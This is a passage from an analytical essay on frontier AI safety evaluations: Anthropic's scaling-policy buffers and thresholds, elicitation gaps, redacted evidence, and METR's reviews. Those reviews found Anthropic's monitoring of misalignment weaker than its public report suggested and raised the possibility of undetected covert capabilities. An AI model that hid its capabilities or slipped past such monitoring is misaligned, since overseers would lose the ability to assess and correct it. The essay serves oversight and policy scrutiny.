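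With a 6x buffer, the test triggers when the model appears to be at *D*/6. A model that just avoids triggering it could really be at *G* × *D*/6. On the day of the test, it is below the dangerous level only if

*G* ≤ 6

Anthropic can then raise the model's effective compute fourfold before the next test. Just before that test, the model could be at 4*G* × *D*/6, so it is below the dangerous level only if

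4*G* ≤ 6, or *G* ≤ 1.5

In the earlier example, if *G* were 3, the model that appeared to be at 99 units would really be at 297, well below the dangerous level of 600. By the end of the interval it would be at 1,188, almost twice that level.

The limit is the buffer divided by the interval, so a developer can raise it by widening the buffer or testing more often.

| Buffer | Interval between tests | Largest *G* covered on test day | Largest *G* covered just before the next test |
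|---|---|---|---|
| 6x | 4x | 6 | 1.5 |
| 6x | 2x | 6 | 3 |
| 20x | 4x | 20 | 5 |

The 1.5 limit clearly applies to a model still in training, whose weights someone could steal. It can also matter for a released model, even though that model gains no further pretraining, because the model may have been released without a comprehensive assessment. In the March 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic required one only if a model was at least 4x ahead of the last model that had received one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could also order one. Without either of those other triggers, a new model 3.9x ahead could go on sale after only preliminary tests.

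An elicitation gap of 1.5 is small. Most of the techniques in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. If testers miss one technique equivalent to a factor of 5, a 6x buffer covers the error on the day of the test but not until the next scheduled test. Covering that whole period would take a 20x buffer, or a new test every time effective compute rose by 20%. The survey's figures come from older models, and only techniques that the testers failed to use count towards *G*, so a careful tester might well keep it below 1.5. But in that case the verdict is sound because the elicitation was good, and the margin adds little.

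These limits describe the worst case, a model just below the trigger. A model that appears to be at a sixtieth of the dangerous level is safe on test day unless the testers underestimated its capability by a factor of 60. The buffer also does not have to last forever, because repeating the same error at the next test would only delay the warning. The model would still appear four times as capable as before, and the test would probably trigger.

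Anthropic later adopted a way to restore some of the margin. Under the 2025 edition, if a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. With a 2x limit and the original buffer, the design could tolerate a *G* of 3. But the rule was optional, and it worked only if someone noticed that the model was close to the threshold, which weak elicitation makes less likely.

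### What the buffer was for

Anthropic designed the buffer mainly to keep models from overshooting a threshold between tests, and the growth it allowed in that time used up most of the buffer. The company handled elicitation separately. Its 2023 policy placed a model at ASL-3 if the model already had a dangerous ability or could gain it through further techniques for less than 1% of its training cost. These techniques included fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and better prompts. Anthropic therefore expected its testers to find cheap improvements, and a tester who skipped one had not measured everything the policy covered.

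Anthropic sometimes relied on the buffer to cover elicitation errors. If it discovered that a released model had been under-elicited and could pass the tests, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that in most cases it would not have to withdraw the model. It also relied on the buffer when testing models in mid-training, which had not yet had all their fine-tuning. It suggested that higher safety levels might need a wider buffer to allow for progress in elicitation. Anthropic expected the same 6x buffer to cover both training growth and elicitation errors, but it compared the buffer's size only with the growth.

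Another difficulty is that the buffer is measured in effective compute, which the 2023 policy defined as roughly the computation a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic tracked it through measures such as loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Giving a model a debugger or fifty attempts does not change its loss, but may sharply increase its ability to break into a computer. Comparing an elicitation gap with the buffer therefore requires converting the gap into an equivalent amount of training, as Davidson and colleagues did in their survey.

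Anthropic did not know how to do this. In the 2025 edition, it measured elicitation improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. It also called measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the concept. The limit of 1.5 is therefore correct as arithmetic, but neither Anthropic nor its critics could tell whether a given test had exceeded it.

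No one had measured the 6x buffer either. To place a test six times below the dangerous level, a developer must know how a dangerous ability grows with effective compute. In its 2024 reflections, Anthropic said it hoped to be able to predict in future how much more capable the next generation of models would be in a given area. The 2023 policy says only that Anthropic had "aimed" for a 6x buffer, so the number should be read as a goal.

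### Whether the thresholds stayed in place

A safety margin also gives no protection if the developer moves the trigger whenever a model gets close to it. Anthropic changed its trigger for autonomy several times between 2023 and 2026.

| Edition | Ability that triggered action | What Anthropic said would follow |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Passing half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | ASL-3 safeguards |
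| March 2025, checkpoint | Doing a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks alone | Aim to meet, or be close to meeting, ASL-3 security, and start testing for the full threshold |
| March 2025, lower threshold | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress into one | Security and monitoring projects, with a strong argument for safety only a recommendation to the industry |

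Part of the change came from an ambiguity in the 2023 policy. Its main text used a 50% success rate to define the dangerous level, while its appendix described the same rate as a cautious figure that provided the buffer. In 2024 Anthropic treated it as a yellow line, meaning a warning level set below the dangerous one. One critic accused the company of quietly ignoring its own threshold, but later withdrew the charge and apologised because the policy had been unclear.

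Anthropic also replaced the five placeholder tasks. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which reviewed its first year under the policy, the company said the new tests were more accurate but admitted that it had not been clear how or where to record such changes. Replacing the tasks did not break a promise, because Anthropic had warned in the 2023 policy that they would almost certainly change.

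The later changes affected the level of ability itself. In 2023, a model that could do half of a set of tasks lasting a few hours needed the full ASL-3 safeguards. By 2025, a similar ability was a checkpoint at which Anthropic aimed only to be close to the ASL-3 security standard. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) points out that the single AI research threshold in the 2026 edition is the measure Anthropic had earlier used for the higher of its two levels. Anthropic dropped the lower level, automating an entry-level researcher, along with its commitment to make a case for safety when a model reached that level.

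Anthropic may have been right each time. The original threshold was a guess about models that did not yet exist, and it concerned self-replication, whereas the later ones concern AI research. If the original threshold was much too low, raising it corrected an unnecessarily wide margin. But Anthropic both made the decision to raise it and benefited from the change, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company was correcting the margin or using it up.

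METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning that it scored too high for them to rule anything out. Anthropic still argued that the model could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. It had surveyed staff who used the model, asking among other things whether it had less than a 50% chance of becoming a substitute for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to scaffolding or tools. In 2024, Zac had not wanted a forecast of better elicitation to determine whether Anthropic paused, but by 2026 Anthropic was using a similar forecast to help support its conclusion about the model.

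Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests in October 2024, from three months of accumulated improvements to six. A critic quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called this weaker than the original rule and objected that Anthropic now promised only to test "routinely", with no firm maximum interval.

Better testing could compensate for a longer interval, since a lower *G* leaves more room for growth, but the margin was already small. If new prompts and tools multiply a model's abilities by 1.2 every three months, measured in effective compute, and training also uses the full 4x, the original 6x buffer leaves room for a *G* of 1.25 with tests every three months, but only 1.04 with tests every six months.

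The 2025 edition gave no figure like 6x in its rules for assessing models, so outsiders could no longer check the margin by arithmetic. Anthropic instead had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It said this included headroom for a model that was stolen or fine-tuned in the months after testing, though such effects were very difficult to estimate. Staff also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of testing. This was close to what the reader had asked for in 2024, and it tied the margin directly to elicitation. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

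Anthropic also made this reply directly in its October 2024 review. It said that on some tests it might have got slightly better results with standard techniques. It named chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several answers. It concluded that its methods still showed the models to be "sufficiently far from the thresholds". That may be true, and Anthropic deserves some credit for reporting its own shortcomings. But the announcement doesn't give the size of the missed improvement or the distance to the thresholds, so readers cannot tell whether the distance was larger than the improvement.

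### Pressure to stay below the line

Anthropic said in its 2024 reflections that it specified worrying test results in advance partly to keep commercial pressure to release products from relaxing its standards. These thresholds might be crude or arbitrary, but everyone could see whether a model had crossed them.

Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* what happened inside Anthropic as models approached the higher thresholds. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the third version of its policy. The views he gives are his own, not the company's.

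The pressure Karnofsky describes came from two thresholds, one for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Crossing either would probably have required Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do that within the two years or so in which such models might arrive, except by pausing development or slowing it to a similar degree. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in it.

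He writes that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

Karnofsky had reason to stress the pressure, since it supported the change he was proposing. But a senior employee would find this awkward to admit about his employer, which makes it more believable. His view that no call was unreasonable is weaker evidence, because he was advising on the policy when the company made those calls. People under pressure can also reach a wrong verdict through choices they can defend, such as accepting a slightly weaker test or stopping the search for better prompts a little early.

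This pressure especially weakens the argument from margins. A wide margin makes a test trigger early, often before the model is dangerous. If a trigger means an expensive pause, staff will see many of those pauses as unnecessary and have a reason to narrow the margin or redesign the test, and that reason gets stronger as the consequences of a trigger become more severe.

Karnofsky also doubts that there is a single line from which to measure a margin. He describes a "grey zone" between the point where a developer can no longer show that a risk is low and the point where it can convince others that the risk is high. Anthropic had been in that zone with biological weapons for more than nine months, even after running a large controlled trial. If danger increases gradually over a wide range, *D* is not a single point, so "six times below *D*" has no exact meaning. A developer could still measure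 its margin from the bottom of the zone, but the trigger would then come even earlier.

The third version of the policy removed much of the penalty for reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and it no longer implied that it would pause unilaterally if it could not keep risks acceptably low. It argued that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace of development. It also said it could not specify in advance which tests would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. It would publish a Risk Report every three to six months assessing the overall level of risk. Karnofsky expects such a report to be easier to write honestly when its conclusion does not trigger a drastic penalty.

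Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, accept much of this reasoning. They agree that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and they prefer honesty about constraints to promises the company would not keep. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. But they argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because under the old promise such a release would have done more damage to its reputation. They also note that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

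The change gives staff less reason to keep a verdict below a threshold, but it also removes the fixed threshold that let outsiders notice when a verdict was too convenient. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the tests on Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new version, describes less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but the model had saturated many of the tests and the conclusion involved judgment calls. A developer in that position can no longer answer the charge of weak elicitation by pointing to the gap between a model's score and a threshold.

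### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind began with a design similar to Anthropic's. In its first framework, from 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned early-warning tests whose alert thresholds would leave a buffer below each critical capability level.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached one of these thresholds, the alert threshold for the first critical level of help with cyberattacks, though not the critical level itself. The company kept the model available and said it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

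The alert therefore led Google DeepMind to prepare, as an early warning should. Because it did not force the company to withdraw a product, Google DeepMind had less reason than Anthropic had under its old policy to deny that its model had crossed the threshold. But this lighter response was safe only if the tests were roughly accurate. If they understated Gemini's capabilities by more than the gap between the two thresholds, the model had already reached the critical level, and people were using it while the company was still preparing its safeguards.

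## The reply that stronger evidence cannot be published

A margin gives little protection if the test result is badly wrong, so a developer may prefer to defend the result itself. It can deny that its testing was weak by saying that the scores in its system card are only part of its evidence, and that it withholds the rest because publishing it would help the wrong people. If it is right, outsiders such as Stein-Perlman find the verdicts poorly explained because they cannot read the documents that explain them.

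### What an attacker could learn from a test report

Researchers use the word infohazard for true information that could help someone do harm if published. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) take the problem seriously in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, although they want developers to publish more. Their examples of infohazards are detailed instructions for acquiring a chemical or biological weapon, details of how to carry out critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens.

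A thorough test of biological ability can contain a good deal of information that would help an attacker. Experts write questions about the steps where weapon makers are likely to fail, and the answer key explains how to get past them. The threat model behind the test identifies the hardest step for a novice, so an attacker could learn from it where to spend money or look for expert help.

Elicitation methods are hard to publish for a similar reason. A prompt that gets a tester past a model's refusals may also work for an attacker, and software that helps a model break into a test network can help it break into a real one. Because a method that works better is also more useful to attackers, a developer's best evidence of careful testing may be the material it has most reason to keep secret.

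A result can also do harm without technical detail, by drawing attention to a kind of attack that people had not thought of trying. McCaslin and colleagues count this "attention hazard" among the good reasons to leave something out.

Some reasons for secrecy don't involve attackers. A published test question may end up in the training data of the next model, which could then answer it from memory. An Anthropic employee has pointed out that reviewing internal documents for release takes time and that outsiders may misread them. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to release key information about its tests, "not including sensitive details".

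These are good reasons, but they apply less to the verdicts that critics dispute, which are verdicts of "not dangerous". Such a verdict usually rests on wrong or incomplete answers, and an attacker learns much less from those than from a dangerous model's correct answers. The news that a model failed also gives no one a reason to try it. The questions, threat models and elicitation methods stay hazardous whatever the score, but the developer can usually publish the score and the conditions of the test.

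Developers also accept some attention hazard when they choose to. For example, almost four weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it told the public that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber ability in the model.

### What developers can publish safely

McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard, STREAM, for question-based tests of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and chose 28 criteria that concern only the quality of the reporting. A developer that fully describes a bad test can earn full marks, because readers can then see that the test was bad.

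A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that body. It would need to withhold little of the information required by the criteria most relevant to elicitation.

| Subject | What the developer should publish | What it may hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Number of runs, average or best score, and the statistical uncertainty | No specific exemption |
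| Tools and effort | Prompting, tools, scaffolding, any fine-tuning, and limits on time or tokens | Sensitive techniques, if a third party vouches for the work |
| Refusals | Which safeguards were active, whether testers tried to get round them, and how far refusals affected the result | Methods that would help attackers defeat the safeguards |
| Meaning of the score | Which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose them before the test | No specific exemption |
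| Example question | One question with a sample answer, and how typical it is | Pathogen names, laboratory steps and similar details |

Most of these items are counts, settings or cut-off scores. Knowing that a model had ten attempts and a search engine does not help anyone grow a virus. In one sample entry by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer says in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would call for further tests. A reader could check the verdict against that rule without learning any biology.

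In another sample entry, the developer blacks out the pathogen, the gene and the steps of the protocol. The reader can still see that the answer must be a complete laboratory procedure and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test.

A developer can report its elicitation gap in the same way. A third entry gives an imaginary model's average score as 47.3% in the standard setup and 52.6% with more scaffolding. Adding longer runs and taking the best of five answers raises the score to 63.7%. Critics could see from these figures how much the result depends on the testers' effort, while an attacker would learn only that more effort raises the score.

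STREAM only partly separates dangerous secrets from other kinds. McCaslin and colleagues did not want to force developers to reveal proprietary methods, so a company can also withhold a technique because it is commercially valuable, as long as a third party vouches for the testing. The first version is also not sufficient for uplift studies or for red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely instead of asking it set questions.

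### What developers left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti used the standard, which they had helped write, to compare three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. They discussed each grade as a group and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

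At least one developer met 16 of the 23 relevant criteria at least in part, and none met the other seven. None fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or stated which results would have changed its verdict. An outsider therefore could not tell from any of the three reports whether a low score reflected the model's limits or the testers' methods, or how much higher the score would have had to be to change the verdict.

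The developers also left out different figures. Each of the three reports included a different version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its results but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A developer can hardly argue that a type of figure is too dangerous to publish when a competitor publishes it for much the same test.

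Gemini's results looked much less impressive without human scores for comparison. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published research, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the virology test. The experts' scores were already public, so Google DeepMind could not have protected anyone by omitting them.

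OpenAI's virology result shows how a detail that is safe to publish can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor o1 to pick one correct answer from a list, and both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later recommended asking for every correct answer. In that harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format. OpenAI named the format it used and could not have followed advice that SecureBio had not yet published, but it did not explain how the format might hide a difference between models.

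Anthropic had a better case for withholding a set of 33 questions on biological weapons, which covered "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". But without an example, readers could not tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning a difficult procedure. OpenAI had already shown in 2024 that a developer could publish an example question with the dangerous parts removed.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have said so little about elicitation because the details might help attackers or be commercially valuable. The reports do not show which reason applied. Three reports from one season are also a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

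xAI initially published less than any of these companies. It released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests. When researchers at other companies criticised this, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. At that point nobody outside could tell a thorough set of tests from a careless one. xAI published a model card with results in August, so those results, at least, were not too dangerous to release.

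### How much an assurance is worth

An assurance about secret evidence should persuade a reader only to the extent that a developer with weak evidence would be less likely to give it. The reader's odds that the evidence is strong should change like this:

new odds = old odds × P(assurance | strong evidence) / P(assurance | weak evidence)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer's unpublished evidence is strong. If 90% of developers with strong evidence would assure readers that it is strong, and so would 80% of those with weak evidence, the assurance should raise the reader's estimate only to about 53%. Now suppose an independent reviewer reads the evidence, and would vouch for it 90% of the time if it were strong but only 20% of the time if it were weak. A favourable review should raise the estimate from 50% to about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show why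 it matters whether outsiders have seen the evidence and were free to report what they found.

### What METR found in unpublished material

Anthropic has let METR read unpublished material on several occasions, and the results give some indication of how often the unpublished evidence is stronger than the public evidence.

The early reviews concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model might take on its own. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public would miss. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) drew on an unredacted report about Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, which mildly supports a developer's request for trust, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

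The next review went worse for Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic again shared unpublished material, but METR did not think Anthropic's report supported the conclusion. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary of the survey.

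METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Anthropic's verdict was probably right, but the evidence METR cited for it did not come from Anthropic's private files.

Unpublished evidence was more helpful to Anthropic in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a limit without more hard tasks. METR thought the results fitted the existing trend, and a small amount of unpublished evidence from Anthropic supported this view.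 METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks.

Among METR's reviews, this is the clearest case of a developer's private evidence supporting a conclusion about capability. But that evidence only added to METR's own tests, and METR did not describe it in enough detail for readers to weigh it.

### The October 2026 review

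On October 20, 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its August report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low for its models as of July. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

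Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

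The unpublished version contained examples, missing from the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Some of the withheld evidence was therefore less reassuring than what the public can see, contrary to the reply's assumption.

The review does not show whether Anthropic had drawn out its models' full abilities, because the reviewers read a report and ran no tests of their own for it. But their conclusion makes the question more important. If risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a large elicitation gap would undermine the best reason for thinking so. Anthropic's argument has the same weakness. The first claim in the relevant section of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and the first limitation listed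 is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing such criticism. But when a developer holds a veto, a lack of published criticism is hard to interpret, because the public would not normally learn of a blocked review.

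### A threshold described differently in public and in private

METR had much more access for two documents it published on November 5 about AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's own research. In February, Anthropic's threshold in this area was compressing two years of AI progress into one. The company revised that threshold before the August report.

The public version of that report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

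An underestimate of less than 2% would have been enough to bring that indicator to 2. The public wording accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect this. The private wording contained no method that an attacker or competitor could copy, and Anthropic evidently allowed it when reviewing METR's text in November.

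The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers a later period and shows the limits of even a well-informed outside check. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

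Readers can check only some of the reasoning. On a combined index of benchmark scores, METR found that progress had sped up by a factor of about 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including most of what METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took METR to imply that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the published one. If he is right, the stronger evidence that Anthropic could not publish was evidence of greater capability.

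Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had by then crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about it.

The assessment did not check elicitation either. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of their abilities. If Anthropic's testers had missed an ability, METR would probably have missed it too.

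### Secrets kept from competitors

Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It did not cite a need to keep information from terrorists or hackers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that he defended them as protecting commercial secrets that might help rival labs speed up.

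This can be a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If AI is advancing too fast for safeguards to keep up, a developer may make the problem worse by explaining how it doubled its pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, so it would have been odd for the company to publish instructions for speeding up two months later.

But a company would want to keep these secrets from its competitors even if a faster race posed no danger, so its wish for secrecy is weak evidence of the hazard. The argument also covers only methods and measurements that would help competitors work them out. It gives no reason to withhold the number of attempts in a biology test or the score that would have changed a verdict, because these are of almost no use to a competitor or an attacker.

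### Who can read the evidence and who can redact it

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to that of employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), a Japanese news editor, reports that their access to internal tools and systems is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that they received company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their risk analyses, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

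METR can also tell readers whether Anthropic used its right to redact and whether an important finding depends on the redacted material. It did both in November and included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures prevent a developer from quietly removing an inconvenient finding, but METR still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

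OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company on an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more for a finding about a model's capabilities than for most research, because a warning published after the model's release cannot affect the decision to release it.

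Anthropic also revised the redaction rules in its policy in 2026. Its August risk report lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the changes since the previous report, along with how the company governs and reviews these documents.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, lets large developers redact the safety documents they must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law therefore protects commercial secrets as well as information that would be dangerous to publish, but a developer that follows it should at least tell readers which kind it is withholding.

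Cotra doubts that outside reviewers can make up for missing evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety when companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could prove false. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so a reviewer who vouches for a company's conclusion adds one more opinion. In her view, the field cannot develop standards while it depends on judgments that other researchers cannot examine.

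Her objection is strongest for the risk she is discussing, loss of human control over AI. Elicitation is easier to check. A reviewer with access to a developer's records can see how many attempts a model had, which tools it used, how often it refused and whether its score was still rising when the test stopped. A reviewer with access to the model can also repeat the test with a larger budget or better software and measure how much the score improves. Neither check requires the developer to publish a dangerous question or a valuable technique.

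## The reply that better testing costs too much time and money

Repeating a test with a larger budget or better software takes computing power and expert time, and can delay a release. Developers and their staff have given these reasons for testing less than critics want. These reasons alone cannot support a verdict on a model's capabilities. A developer must also show either that the missing work would not have changed the verdict or that no feasible test could have settled the question.

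### Frequent releases and short schedules

Anthropic makes the most sympathetic version of the practical argument when it claims that testing every three months left too little time for better tests. This is plausible, because a team that is always running the current tests has little time to build new ones. But the argument depends on how Anthropic used the time it saved by testing every six months instead. Its testing became less thorough in at least one respect, with a single attempt at AI research tasks instead of the ten it had planned.

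OpenAI's schedule shrank much further. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report from that April that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, and that people involved described the work as less thorough and short of resources. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, which require custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, it had run them only on older, less capable models.

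Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. The company also said no common standard required steps such as fine-tuning, and it followed best practices and documented them. Automation is a fair answer to part of the complaint, since a benchmark that runs overnight does not need six months, but automated tests do not replace fine-tuning or expert judgment.

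When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. But Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised that update because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

An earlier case shows how a shortcut can affect a test's conclusion. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers of its system card noticed that the model often scored below its preview version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an explanation from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon. According to Roon, OpenAI had run the dangerous capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved before training ended, which followed instructions less well than the released model. Roon said progress was so rapid that the company had to write more system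 cards, and that these tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous rather than to show off their abilities.

That purpose makes the shortcut worse. A company that wants to certify safety can test a stronger version than the one it will release, because if the stronger version lacks a dangerous ability, the weaker one probably does too. Testing a weaker version gives no such assurance. Poor instruction-following is also a common reason that models fail tests of abilities they have, so testing the checkpoint added the kind of error that elicitation should remove. A few months later, OpenAI told the Financial Times that its checkpoints were nearly identical to its final models, which is hard to reconcile with Roon's account of o1.

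Developers have a legitimate reason to test checkpoints, since waiting for the final version leaves less time before release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers test a late checkpoint and then use automated measurements to confirm that the final model has not changed too much. The Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far, and says developers therefore make cautious estimates of how much a model might still improve.

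OpenAI handled GPT-5 more carefully in 2025. The "pro" version has the same weights but uses more computation on each question by working in parallel. OpenAI reran only its biology safety tests in this setting. It considered the ordinary results strong proxies for the rest, but the model was already near the High threshold in biology, and extra computation might raise its scores. This was a reasonable way to limit testing, and OpenAI explained it in the system card. It had earlier released o3-pro without a new card, and Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at the company, responded that if OpenAI had not thought a full assessment was a good use of time, it should just say so.

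Developers can also change their release schedules. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took this as a guide for the future, in which companies would give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts lasted.

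### What each improvement costs

Many of the improvements that critics ask for cost very little. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed for biological weapons, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI rescored the same answers and counted those refusals as successes, the score rose to 90% without any new testing. The higher score overstates the model's ability, since it would have got some of the answers wrong, but it gives a cautious upper limit.

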